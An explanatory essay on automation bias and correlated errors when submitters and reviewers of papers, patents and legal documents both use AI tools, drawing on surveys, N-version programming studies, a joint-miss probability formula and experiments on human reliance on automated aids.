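# Automation bias when AI-written submissions are reviewed with AI tools

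## What changes when both sides of a review use AI

Many documents take effect only after someone other than their author approves them. Referees judge a manuscript before a journal prints it, a patent examiner decides whether an application deserves a patent, an auditor checks a company's accounts, and a judge reads lawyers' briefs. Part of their job is to find errors before other people rely on the document. The submitter is the person or organisation that prepares the document, and the reviewer is the person who judges it. A defect is an error that a sound review should find, such as a statistical test that does not fit the data, a patent claim on something that already exists, or a citation of a court case that never happened.

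Large language models (LLMs, or simply models) are AI systems that learn from text and can write and assess whole documents. They became widely known to the public through ChatGPT, released in November 2022. A submitter can now use a model to draft a document and check it for mistakes. A reviewer can use a review tool, meaning a model or any other AI system that summarises the document, searches for related material, flags problems or drafts the verdict.

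### Four checks in a row

Where both parties use AI, a defect has to get past four checks:

1. The submitter's tool should remove the mistakes that a machine finds cheaply, such as totals that do not add up or a step missing from a proof. The same tool may have written the text, in which case it can also be where the defect came from.
2. The submitter's own reading should add knowledge that is not on the page. An author knows which samples the laboratory threw away, and a lawyer knows what the client actually said.
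3. The reviewer's tool should add reach. At the US patent office, for example, an AI model ranks earlier documents by their similarity to the application. According to USPTO (2026), the better ranking lets examiners finish with fewer searches and fewer results to look through.
4. The reviewer's own reading should add the judgement of an expert who has no stake in approval and who answers for the verdict. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) wrote this into its 2026 rules, which Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reproduce: reviewers had to read the whole body of the paper and were responsible for everything in their reviews, whatever tools they used.

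A review tool that finds most defects in raw drafts may find far fewer in documents that a similar tool has already cleaned, because the easy ones are gone. The patent example also shows that a review can be faster because people check less. Looking through fewer results does no harm if the ranking is good, but the examiner will miss the decisive document if it is ranked too low.

Either party may of course do without AI, which gives four combinations.

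| Submitter | Reviewer | Checks between a defect and approval |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | No AI | Two human readings |
| AI | No AI | The submitter's tool and two human readings |
| No AI | AI | Two human readings and the reviewer's tool |
| AI | AI | Two tools and two human readings |

The last row has the most checks, but counting them is a good measure of safety only if they fail on different defects. When only one side uses AI, a person working without any tool on the other side still checks whatever the tool overlooks. The main question is then the familiar one of whether the tool helps or misleads its user. When both sides use AI, it is also unclear whether the four checks are still separate.

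The submitter's check and the reviewer's check can stop being separate in two ways. First, the two tools may be the same model, or similar models, and overlook the same things. These are shared errors, meaning mistakes that two checks both make on the same items more often than chance would produce. Second, the submitter may skim a passage because a tool has gone over it, and the reviewer may then skim it for the same reason, so that nobody reads it closely.

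Bradley Emi of Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, makes a version of this argument about peer review in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (2025). Emi supposes that most authors already ask a model to criticise their paper before they submit it, so a model's review mostly repeats objections they have seen. This is plausible, though Emi did not test which defects either round of criticism found. The second tool could still add something, since it may be a different model or search documents that the submitter never consulted. Submitters can also ignore good warnings, so a reviewer's tool is useful when it repeats a warning about a real flaw that the author left in. Some submitters try to add a second check themselves, like the attorney who used one AI tool to check the output of another.

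### Automation bias and related terms

Automation bias, the human part of the problem, predates language models. Psychologists first studied it in settings such as aviation and healthcare, where people have long worked with automatic aids.

Automation bias means giving an automated system's output more weight than the evidence warrants instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For example, an auditor shows automation bias if an AI summary of a long lease gives the wrong end date and the auditor enters that date in the working papers without opening the lease.

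Under this definition, automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is overlooking a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, a referee works through a tool's list of five weaknesses in a manuscript and never notices that the study has no proper control group. A commission error is following a tool's wrong advice although contrary evidence was available. A patent examiner commits one by rejecting a claim because the tool reports that an earlier patent covers it, when the text of that patent, open on the same screen, describes something else. Commission errors can penalise a sound document as well as let defects through, so a count of missed defects will not capture all the harm.

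Complacency is checking an automated system's work less often or less closely than its error rate warrants. An auditor who opened the source document behind every AI summary in January, but opens only one in twenty by June, has become complacent if the tool still makes the mistakes that justified checking every summary. If the tool has proved reliable, checking one in twenty may be enough.

Researchers disagree about whether complacency and automation bias are distinct. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, noted that earlier work had mostly treated them separately, and proposed a single model based on attention. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, use the terms interchangeably for simplicity. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* separates them. It uses "automation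 bias" for a clinician accepting the system's guidance and no longer looking for confirmation, and "complacency" for the conditions in which people are least likely to catch the system's errors: a generally reliable system, several tasks at once and the end of a shift.

Distinguishing complacency from automation bias is useful in document review. Complacency shows in how much a reviewer opens and reads, but automation bias can persist even when the reviewer opens everything, if the reviewer then trusts the tool's verdict over what they saw. A rule that forces reviewers to read more would address complacency but might not reduce the bias.

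A model's own rating errors are distinct from automation bias. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had twelve models review 898 conference papers and compared the models' ratings with those of the human referees. Most models were too generous, especially to weaker papers. On one conference's ten-point scale, Llama-3.3-70B rated papers 1.81 points higher than the humans on average, while GPT-5.4 rated them 0.54 points lower. Automation bias occurs when a referee who thought a paper weak sees a model's generous rating and raises the score without a reason from the paper itself. Deliberate deception by a submitter is a separate problem, and at least one conference now treats hidden instructions to AI reviewers as research misconduct.

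### How common AI is on each side

The best-known figure for reviewers is that more than half of them use AI in peer review. Li and colleagues credit it to a survey by the journal Nature, but it came from the publisher Frontiers, which surveyed 1,645 active researchers in May and June 2025. *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025), the publisher's announcement, reports that 53% of reviewers use AI tools. *AI in peer review* (2025), its guide for young researchers, reports more modestly that 53% have tried AI while reviewing, mostly to polish reports or summarise sections. Only around 19% use it to examine methods, statistics or the logic of an argument. The 19% matters more for error detection, because using a model to polish a finished review doesn't add a check on the paper.

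Other surveys of researchers found lower rates of AI use. IOP Publishing's *AI and peer review 2025* (2025) found that 32% of respondents in the physical sciences had used generative AI when reviewing. *Peer review in the age of AI* cites a *Nature* survey of over 5,000 researchers, in which 8% had used AI to draft a manuscript.

Kim and colleagues have more recent and more detailed figures from ICML 2026, which assigned some reviewers to a total ban on LLMs and others to a policy that allowed limited help. Of 1,311 reviewers who answered an anonymous survey in July 2026, 50.5% had used an LLM at some point in the process. The share was 91.5% among those allowed to use one and 22.5% among those under the ban. The permissive rules neither allowed nor forbade using an LLM to check technical correctness, and 40.7% of reviewers under those rules reported doing so. That is about double the Frontiers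 share for methods, statistics and logic, but the questions and populations differ, and machine learning researchers are not typical users.

These are self-reports from about 7% of the conference's reviewers, and the organisers had excluded those they caught breaking the ban. Among reviewers who used an LLM, 83.7% said they read and verified its output very or extremely carefully. The same caution applies to that figure, and complacent reviewers would not necessarily know that they were complacent.

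Text detectors avoid the problem of self-report but have other problems. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram's detector on 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews at the management journal *Organization Science*. By February 2026, a majority of submissions and over 30% of reviews contained some AI writing. The figure for submissions is based on abstracts, which the team compared with the full text of about 230 manuscripts and found to be a fair guide on average. If AI-written reviews were spread randomly across submissions, about 15% of the journal's submission–review pairs would have AI text on both sides. Text detectors can't identify whether an author used a model to look for errors, or whether a referee read a model's critique and then wrote the review by hand, and those uses matter most for detecting errors.

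By contrast, reviewers at another machine learning conference, the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, seem to have relied on AI writing more than authors did. Emi's analysis classed 21% of reviews as fully AI-generated, more than half as involving some AI, and 9% of papers as mostly AI text. Emi's company sells the detector and has an interest in the problem looking large, but when it ran the detector on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, it found almost no false alarms.

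AI use has also spread in courts and patent offices. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that the share of attorneys using AI rose from 30% to 62% in two years, with legal research the most common use. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) describes a survey of a random sample of 502 US federal judges, of whom 112 replied in December 2025. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. An October 2025 memorandum, Hanlon's *Advance Notice of Change to the MPEP* (2025), requires US patent examiners to run the office's AI similarity search on every utility or plant application, which means all applications except those for design patents.

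None of these surveys measures how often AI was used both to write and to review the same document, but their results make it hard to assume that this is rare. Gartenberg and colleagues describe a possible future in which tired referees withdraw and AI agents are left to evaluate AI-generated submissions. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) raises the possibility of a similar feedback loop.

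### Why the net effect is an open question

Human review was already unreliable before reviewers used AI. Kim and colleagues recount an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which researchers deliberately inserted an error into a paper to measure detection. One of 79 human reviews identified it. GPT-4, a model from 2023, could find some flaws of this kind, so even a mediocre tool could help where unaided reviewers catch so little.

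In the 2017 medical experiment *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants prescribed drugs with or without software that raised alerts about errors. Prescribing errors fell by 58.8% when the software was correct and rose by 86.6% when it was incorrect. When it failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no software. If both effects start from the same number of errors per case, a tool like this does more good than harm once it is right in about 60% of cases. Most tools that people would buy should be at least that accurate.

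If the submitter's AI tool resembles the reviewer's, it will already have removed many of the defects that the reviewer's tool would have caught. Those that remain are disproportionately ones the reviewer's tool misses or misjudges. The document may still be better than it would have been without AI, since it entered review with fewer defects. But the reviewer's tool may do little to catch the remaining defects, or may make a human reader less likely to notice them. Which effect is larger depends on how similar the tools are and how much people still read. Researchers have begun to study both sides together, in one case across 125,000 paper–review pairs, but most of the evidence still concerns one check at a time.

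## How to calculate the chance that an error passes every check

If two checks fail independently, the chance that a defect passes both is the product of their miss rates. For example, if the submitter's tool and the reviewer's tool each miss 26% of defects, 0.26 × 0.26, or just under 7%, pass both. If a human reviewer then misses 40% of those, fewer than 3% of the original defects pass all three checks.

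Multiplying the checks' miss rates is valid only if each check is equally likely to miss an error whether or not the previous check missed it. That is a strong assumption for two readings of the same document, because some errors are harder for any reader or tool to notice. Almost any of them will notice a column that doesn't add up, but if the laboratory mislabelled two samples before the document was written, nearly all of them will miss it.

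### Programs that failed together

Software engineers tested the assumption of independent failures decades ago, because N-version programming depended on it. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the answer most of them give. This protects against errors only to the extent that the versions fail on different inputs.

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Nine students were at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, and they were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on a million more. A separate, heavily tested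 program supplied the right answers.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, that would have happened on about 126 tests, going by the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The students had made the same mistakes without any contact with each other. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds numbers. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every fault that several programs shared appeared at both universities, so one department's teaching can't explain the overlap.

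Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original conclusion was fairly narrow. It covered one small application, and they wrote that the method might still work, but less well than the theory of independent failures predicts. Their data support this. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), majority votes among three of the programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some trios did worse than some single programs.

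*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of students. Agents running 23 different models received the original specification, and 48 of the programs they wrote passed the 200 entry tests. In a million further tests, two or more of these programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

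Voting helped here too, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. However, 68% of the trios never failed, while the rest failed about 416 times each. A trio fails only when at least two of its programs fail on the same input, so voting removed the errors unique to one program and kept the shared ones. Using different models helps to some extent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that three-way voting achieved 44% of the gain possible if the programs failed independently when they came from more than one model, and 27% when one model wrote all three.

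### The joint-miss formula

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained that programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. They defined θ(x) as the proportion of all potential programmers whose programs would fail on input x. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so the next program is more likely to fail on it too.

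The same reasoning works for checks on a document. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) applied it to fault detection in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, replacing inputs with faults and programs with procedures for finding them. In document review, θ₁(x) is the probability that the first check misses defect x, and θ₂(x) is the probability that the second does. Averaging each over all the defects in unchecked drafts gives the two ordinary miss rates, m₁ and m₂.

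Now assume that for any given defect the two checks succeed or fail separately, like two coin tosses whose odds depend on the defect. The probability that both miss x is then θ₁(x) × θ₂(x). Averaged over all defects, this becomes

P(both miss) = E[θ₁(x)θ₂(x)] = m₁m₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

E stands for the average, and Cov is the covariance. The covariance is positive if defects that are hard for one check tend to be hard for the other, negative if they tend to be easy for the other, and zero if there is no such relation. The product m₁m₂ is the chance that an error passes both checks if they are independent, and the covariance term corrects for any dependence between them.

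If both checks are of the same kind, θ₁ and θ₂ are the same function and the covariance becomes the variance of θ, which can't be negative. Eckhardt and Lee studied this case and proved that failures are independent only if θ is constant, meaning that every input is equally difficult. Hardly any real task is like that, so running the same kind of check twice will nearly always leave more defects than you would calculate by multiplying their failure probabilities.

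Littlewood and Miller generalised the result to different methods in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). The covariance of two different methods' miss probabilities can be smaller than the variance of either. It can even be negative, and then the pair misses fewer defects than independence predicts. With more than two checks, one still multiplies the miss probabilities for each defect first, then averages across defects.

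The correction matters most when failures are rare. In an invented example by Littlewood and colleagues, each of two programs fails on 0.58% of inputs. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail on 0.0034% of inputs. In the example, both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as many, because all the failures occur on a small group of difficult inputs.

### An invented example with 100 defects

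Suppose a batch of drafts contains 100 defects, 80 easy and 20 hard. The submitter's tool finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, so it finds 72 + 2 = 74. The submitter corrects all of these, which leaves 26 defects, 8 easy and 18 hard.

The reviewer then uses the same kind of tool. It would also have found 74% of the defects in the original drafts, but it now finds 90% of the 8 left in one group and 10% of the 18 left in the other. That comes to about 9 defects, or 35% of the 26 that remained. Seventeen defects are still missed, while multiplying the two miss rates predicts about 7. The formula also gives 17%, because m₁m₂ is 0.068 and the variance is 0.102, which add up to 0.17.

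The tool's detection rate fell because the submitter's check raised the share of hard defects from one-fifth to more than two-thirds, not because the tool became worse. A supplier who tests a review tool on raw drafts could accurately advertise a detection rate of 74% for such drafts, but a reviewer whose submitters all use similar tools should expect about half that rate.

Other tools in the reviewer's hands would produce very different results from the same 26 defects.

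| Reviewer's tool | Found in raw drafts | Found among the 26 | Defects remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind: 90% of easy, 10% of hard | 74% | 9 (35%) | 17 |
| 50% of easy and 50% of hard | 50% | 13 (50%) | 13 |
| 74% of easy and 74% of hard | 74% | 19 (74%) | 7 |
| Opposite strengths: 70% of easy, 90% of hard | 74% | 22 (84%) | 4 |

The tool in the second row has a clearly lower detection rate on raw drafts than the tool in the first row, but it leaves fewer defects in filtered documents. A reviewer who chooses between tools by their detection rates on raw drafts could therefore easily pick the wrong one.

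The example assumes that a second run of the same kind of tool has an independent chance of catching each defect. If the two tools are identical and always give the same answer on the same text, the second will miss every defect the first missed, and all 26 will remain. A model's answers usually vary somewhat from run to run, and a different instruction can direct it to different parts of a document, so using one model twice would probably leave between 17 and 26 defects in this example.

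A laboratory experiment that Littlewood and colleagues analysed shows how much changing the method of checking can help. Computer science students looked for eight planted faults in each of two railway signalling programs. One group of 27 read the code, and another group of 36 ran tests. Some faults were much easier to find with one method than with the other. For example, 15% of the code readers missed one fault, compared with 94% of the testers.

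Code readers missed 42.6% of the faults on average, and testers missed 48.3%. From the miss rates for each fault, Littlewood and colleagues calculated the share of faults that different pairs of checks would miss. Two code readings would miss 24.4%, two rounds of testing 30.6%, and one of each 18.9%. If the two methods missed faults independently, the mixed pair would miss 20.6%, so the covariance between their miss rates was slightly negative. After one code reading, testing was a better second check than another reading, even though testing alone missed more faults.

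The evidence for a negative covariance is weak, though. It rests on 16 faults and came entirely from the second program. In the first, the mixed pair did slightly worse than independence predicts. Also, nobody in the experiment checked a program that someone else had already corrected. The evidence that mixing methods works better than repeating one is stronger, because that advantage appeared in both programs.

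### Adding the human reviewer

A human reviewer is harder to put into the formula than a second tool, because a person who sees a tool's output may read differently. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) studied this problem in breast cancer screening in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*. The software marks suspicious areas on mammograms, the X-ray images used in screening, and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient. Strigini and colleagues judged it unsafe to combine the software's miss rate with the reader's unaided miss rate, even though there are plenty of data on the latter, because they could not assume that readers perform the same with the software as without it.

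Their alternative divides the reader's misses according to what the software did. Let s be the share of defects that the tool flags. Then

P(reviewer misses) = s × P(reviewer misses, given a flag) + (1 − s) × P(reviewer misses, given no flag)

Assume for the moment that the reviewer acts on every correct flag, so that the first term is zero. Write h₁ for the share that the reviewer finds among defects the tool did not flag, and h₀ for the share that the same reviewer would find in the same documents without any tool. Reviewer and tool together find s + (1 − s)h₁, so the tool improves detection only if

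s + (1 − s)h₁ > h₀

If a reviewer finds 60% of defects unaided and uses a tool that flags half of them, the reviewer must find more than 20% of the rest for the pair to do better than the reviewer alone. With a tool that flags 35%, as in the example above, that threshold rises to 38%. With a tool that flags 74%, the pair would find more than 60% even if the reviewer stopped reading. Relying on the same tool can therefore be safe when submitters don't use AI and harmful when they do.

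In the invented example, the reviewer would find between 15 and 16 of the 26 defects without the tool. The tool reports 9. If the reviewer then finds only a fifth of the other 17, the total is about 12, so the tool has made the review worse even though it reported nothing false about any document.

A reviewer who reads exactly as before cannot fall below the break-even point, because correct flags can only add to what that reviewer finds. Under the assumption about flags, any loss has to come from a change in how the person reads. The more the tool's flags overlap with what the reviewer would have found alone, the less attention the reviewer can lose before the review gets worse. If the reviewer would have found 60% of the flagged defects and 60% of the unflagged ones, h₁ starts at 0.6 and can drop to 0.38 before the tool does harm. If the reviewer would have found every defect that the tool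 flags, h₁ starts at 0.38 and the tool adds nothing, so any loss of attention makes the review worse.

The assumption that reviewers act on every correct flag is optimistic, because tools also raise false alarms, and a reviewer who has dismissed ten of them may then dismiss a correct flag. If the reviewer acts on 90% of correct flags, the required h₁ rises from 0.38 to 0.44 for the tool that flags 35% of defects, and from 0.20 to 0.30 for the one that flags half. The condition also ignores the time that false alarms take and the harm they do to sound documents. A tool might meet the condition and still not be worth using, while one that saves many hours might be worth using even if it doesn't meet the condition.

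The more defects a reviewer finds unaided, the more of the unflagged ones they must find for a tool to help. With a tool that flags half of the defects, someone who finds 80% unaided must still find more than 60% of the unflagged ones, while someone who finds 40% unaided gains even if they find none of them. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, found a pattern of this kind when they reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without software. The software had no significant effect on average, but it helped the readers who were less good at telling cancers from healthy tissue and hindered those who were better at it. This result is consistent with the break-even condition but doesn't test it directly, since that skill includes avoiding false alarms as well as finding cancers.

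### The share caught and the number that remain

People who ask whether AI has made review better may mean the share of defects that review catches, the number left in an average document, or the number left in all approved documents combined. One of these can improve while another gets worse. Suppose the 100 defects in the example are spread over 100 documents, with no human readers for simplicity.

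| Situation | Defects entering review | Share caught at review | Defects remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the reviewer uses a tool, 100 documents | 100 | 74% | 26 |
| Both sides use the same kind of tool, 100 documents | 26 | 35% | 17 |
| Both sides use the same kind of tool, 200 documents | 52 | 35% | 34 |

From the first row to the second, the share of defects caught at review falls by more than half, yet the documents get better. An editor who measured only what the review tool catches would conclude that the process had become much worse. In the third row, each document is as good as in the second, but submissions have doubled because drafting is easier. As a result, more defects reach the public than when submitters had no tool. With these figures, that happens once submissions grow by more than about 53%.

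The number of defects per document matters to a patient whose doctor relies on one particular study, while the total may matter more to someone who searches a whole literature or a patent register. In real reviews, nobody knows how many defects the documents contained before review, and estimates made by comparing two reviews are wrong if both reviews miss the same defects.

All three quantities also count every defect equally. Littlewood and colleagues note that a procedure for checking software can be efficient at finding faults that hardly ever cause trouble and poor at finding those that do. They weight each fault by how often it makes the program fail. A defect in a document could similarly be weighted by the damage it does if someone relies on it. On that measure, a tool that removes 72 typing errors might achieve very little.

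The improvement from 26 defects to 17 depends on the submitter's tool only removing defects. If the tool also writes the text, it may add some. Twelve more hard defects per hundred documents would cancel the gain, because each has an 81% chance of passing both tools.

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) reports a similar effect in a driving simulation. A neural network drove the car, and a separate monitor with its own sensors braked if a crash was imminent. Further training of the network could reduce the share of crashes that the monitor prevented, because a growing share of the network's remaining errors were of kinds the monitor could not handle. Training could also make the network a safer driver on its own but make the car with its monitor less safe. Training can't have this second effect just by removing errors, so it must also introduce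 some dangerous errors that the network did not make before.

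## Why reviewers check less after a tool has checked

A review tool can do harm by changing how closely its user reads. Psychologists have measured such changes since the early 1990s, first with students in flight simulators and later with people checking the output of AI systems. They have found large effects in some conditions and none in others. Nearly all of their experiments involve one person using one tool, so claims about what happens when the submitter also uses a tool are mostly inference.

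### How attention moves away from the evidence

An auditor may open fewer and fewer of the leases behind a tool's summaries after finding that opening one takes five minutes and almost never turns up a mistake, while other work is waiting. But the auditor then learns about the tool's mistakes only from the few leases they still open, so if the tool starts to fail on a new kind of contract, they could take months to notice.

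Reviewers also stop searching a document sooner after a tool has passed it. Without a known error to find, they have no obvious point at which to stop, and stopping early feels safe. Macnamara, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, describes a related risk for researchers who extract data from many earlier studies to pool the results. When a model picks out the key passages of an article, they may neglect the rest. They may also believe they have covered the whole study when the model has read only the main PDF, not the supplementary files. Macnamara presents these as hypotheses to test.

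The tool's verdict can also act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. A referee who sees a model's rating of 7 before forming a view will tend to give a rating closer to 7. In an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024) that Romeo and Conti describe, people judged a defendant's guilt with advice from an AI system. They agreed with its wrong assessments significantly more often when they saw them before reaching their own judgment. Cao and colleagues (2023), whom Romeo and Conti also cite, found that people relied more on the AI's suggestion when they had less time for the final decision, and trusted themselves more when they had spent longer looking at the evidence beforehand.

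In Parasuraman and Manzey's attention-based model, people with several things to do shift their attention from the task the automation handles to the ones it doesn't. When the automation fails, they make omission errors because they aren't looking at the raw evidence. Commission errors can happen the same way, but people also make them when they look at the contradicting evidence and don't take it in. If nothing bad follows, the habit of paying less attention to the automated task grows stronger.

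### The flight-simulator experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency lowers performance. Forty people spent four half-hour sessions on a simplified flight simulation. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The participants had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The share that the routine caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the others.

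After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. One of the constant levels was low, so consistency seems to have mattered as well as high reliability. When participants only had to watch the system, they caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was.

Romeo and Conti cite an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), which found automation bias even in people with only a single task, so a referee with one manuscript and plenty of time may still be susceptible. The review also found more automation bias when the automation's output was hard to verify. Checking whether a statistical model suits the data is harder than checking whether a gauge is in the red, because the referee may have to redo part of the analysis.

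In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment that compared people with and without an automated aid on the same events. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students each completed eight short simulated flights, in which they kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button at each waypoint on a map and watched four gauges. In all, 100 events required a response. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

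| What the aid did | Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no announcement | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

These averages are Skitka's, except the 6.0, which is calculated from the totals. Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event as correct, since it showed that the student had noticed. Students with the aid missed 41% of those events, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions, and nine students followed all six.

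Even so, the aid improved performance overall because it was right so often. It failed on 12% of events. If students had responded the same way to a less reliable aid, with its failures split evenly between silence and wrong instructions, it would have stopped helping once it failed on about 20%. A tool checking documents that a similar tool has already cleaned may miss far more than 20% of the remaining defects. But reviewers without a tool also miss far more than 3% of defects, so a tool has less room to worsen their performance, and the simulator's threshold doesn't apply to them.

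The students relied heavily on the aid even though they thought, on average, that it announced only about 81% of events. It actually announced 94%. They paid less attention to the gauges, but they steered no better than the students without an aid and found the tasks just as difficult. A review tool that saves hours may free experts to think about deeper questions, as people often hope, but the students in this experiment showed no similar benefit.

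In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, pairs of students missed unannounced events and followed wrong instructions as often as students working alone. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the pilot flew and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the instruments and worked through multiplication problems. Over the whole experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, a pair would miss only about 10%.

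The participants were students with a few minutes of practice, and the arithmetic problems may have kept the co-pilots from helping much. Professional pilots in a separate NASA simulation also showed automation bias when they flew in pairs, though Skitka notes that the simulation had no solo pilots for comparison. In the pairs experiment, training students about automation bias lowered commission errors but left omission errors unchanged. For document review, the pairs experiment suggests that a second referee or a co-author adds little if both people rely on the same tool to decide where to look.

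### People who check AI output

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment much closer to document review. The researchers showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked them whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures by hand to control the errors. They also varied three conditions at random. Half of the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one, half could win a bonus for accuracy, and half saw only correct figures with the first three tables while the others saw only wrong ones. The researchers scored the workers on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

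Workers' attitudes towards AI were the best predictor of their performance. A week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had filled in a short survey about AI and automation. Those who viewed both more favourably accepted more wrong figures. Sceptics rejected more correct figures, but they caught enough additional errors to be more accurate overall. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. It is still a correlation, because attitudes can't be assigned at random, and the analysis excludes more than half of the workers, who had no attitude score.

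Workers rejected fewer suggestions when they had to do the extra work of typing in the right figure, so they let more errors through but also raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in the adjusted analysis. Accuracy is a poor measure here if a missed error does more harm than a false alarm. Objecting also takes more work than accepting in many real reviews, because a referee has to explain an objection to a method but need not write anything to accept it.

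The kind of error mattered more than any of the experimental conditions. Workers caught 82% of the wrong digits and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. This weakens the idea that people supply the judgement and machines do the clerical checks. But the experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions. The rule errors may have been hard to catch, and workers might have missed just as many if they had extracted the figures themselves. The experiment is good evidence about who catches an AI's errors and which ones they catch, but weaker evidence that the AI caused the misses.

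Neither the bonus nor the first three tables had a clear effect. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Nourani and colleagues (2022) in which people who first saw a system's strengths relied on it more and made more errors. Three tables may be too few to change an opinion people already hold.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) isolated the effect of the AI label. More than 1,300 Greek teachers saw a piece of student work in their own subject, a checklist of what was right and wrong in it, and a score of five out of ten. The score was always wrong. The work deserved an eight in the harsh condition and a two in the lenient one (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*). The researchers attributed the score at random to an AI system or to a colleague, and the teachers then gave their own grade.

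When the score was too harsh, the teachers' final grades were 22% further from the correct one if they believed an AI had given it. When it was too lenient, the AI label made no significant difference. In document review, following a harsh score means penalising sound work, and following a lenient one means passing a defect. By that comparison, the AI label made the first kind of commission error more likely and had no detectable effect on the second. However, the teachers had a checklist that made the correct grade easy to work out, and reviewers of research papers or patent applications have nothing like it.

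The teachers said that AI was less fair, less competent and less accountable than a human colleague, and most did not want to use it for grading, but this distrust was not enough to prevent the average teacher from deferring to it. The younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers deferred most to harsh AI scores, which is similar to Beck and colleagues' finding that sceptics catch more errors than other people. Dolan reports that teachers took a harsh AI score as a sign of ability and responsibility, which accounted for more than half of the effect. A referee may likewise mistake a model's long list of severe criticisms for rigour.

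Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments, 11 of them in healthcare, with 19,774 participants in total. Expertise helped in most of the experiments but made no one immune to automation bias. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), wrong AI suggestions reduced accuracy on mammograms from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among highly experienced ones. Inexperienced radiologists were more likely to accept an AI's false alarm, but omission errors were about equally common at every level of experience. Matzen and colleagues (2024) found that people had more trouble noticing a target the AI had missed than rejecting a false alarm. If this holds for documents, senior reviewers will be better at rejecting a tool's bad objections than at finding defects it does not flag.

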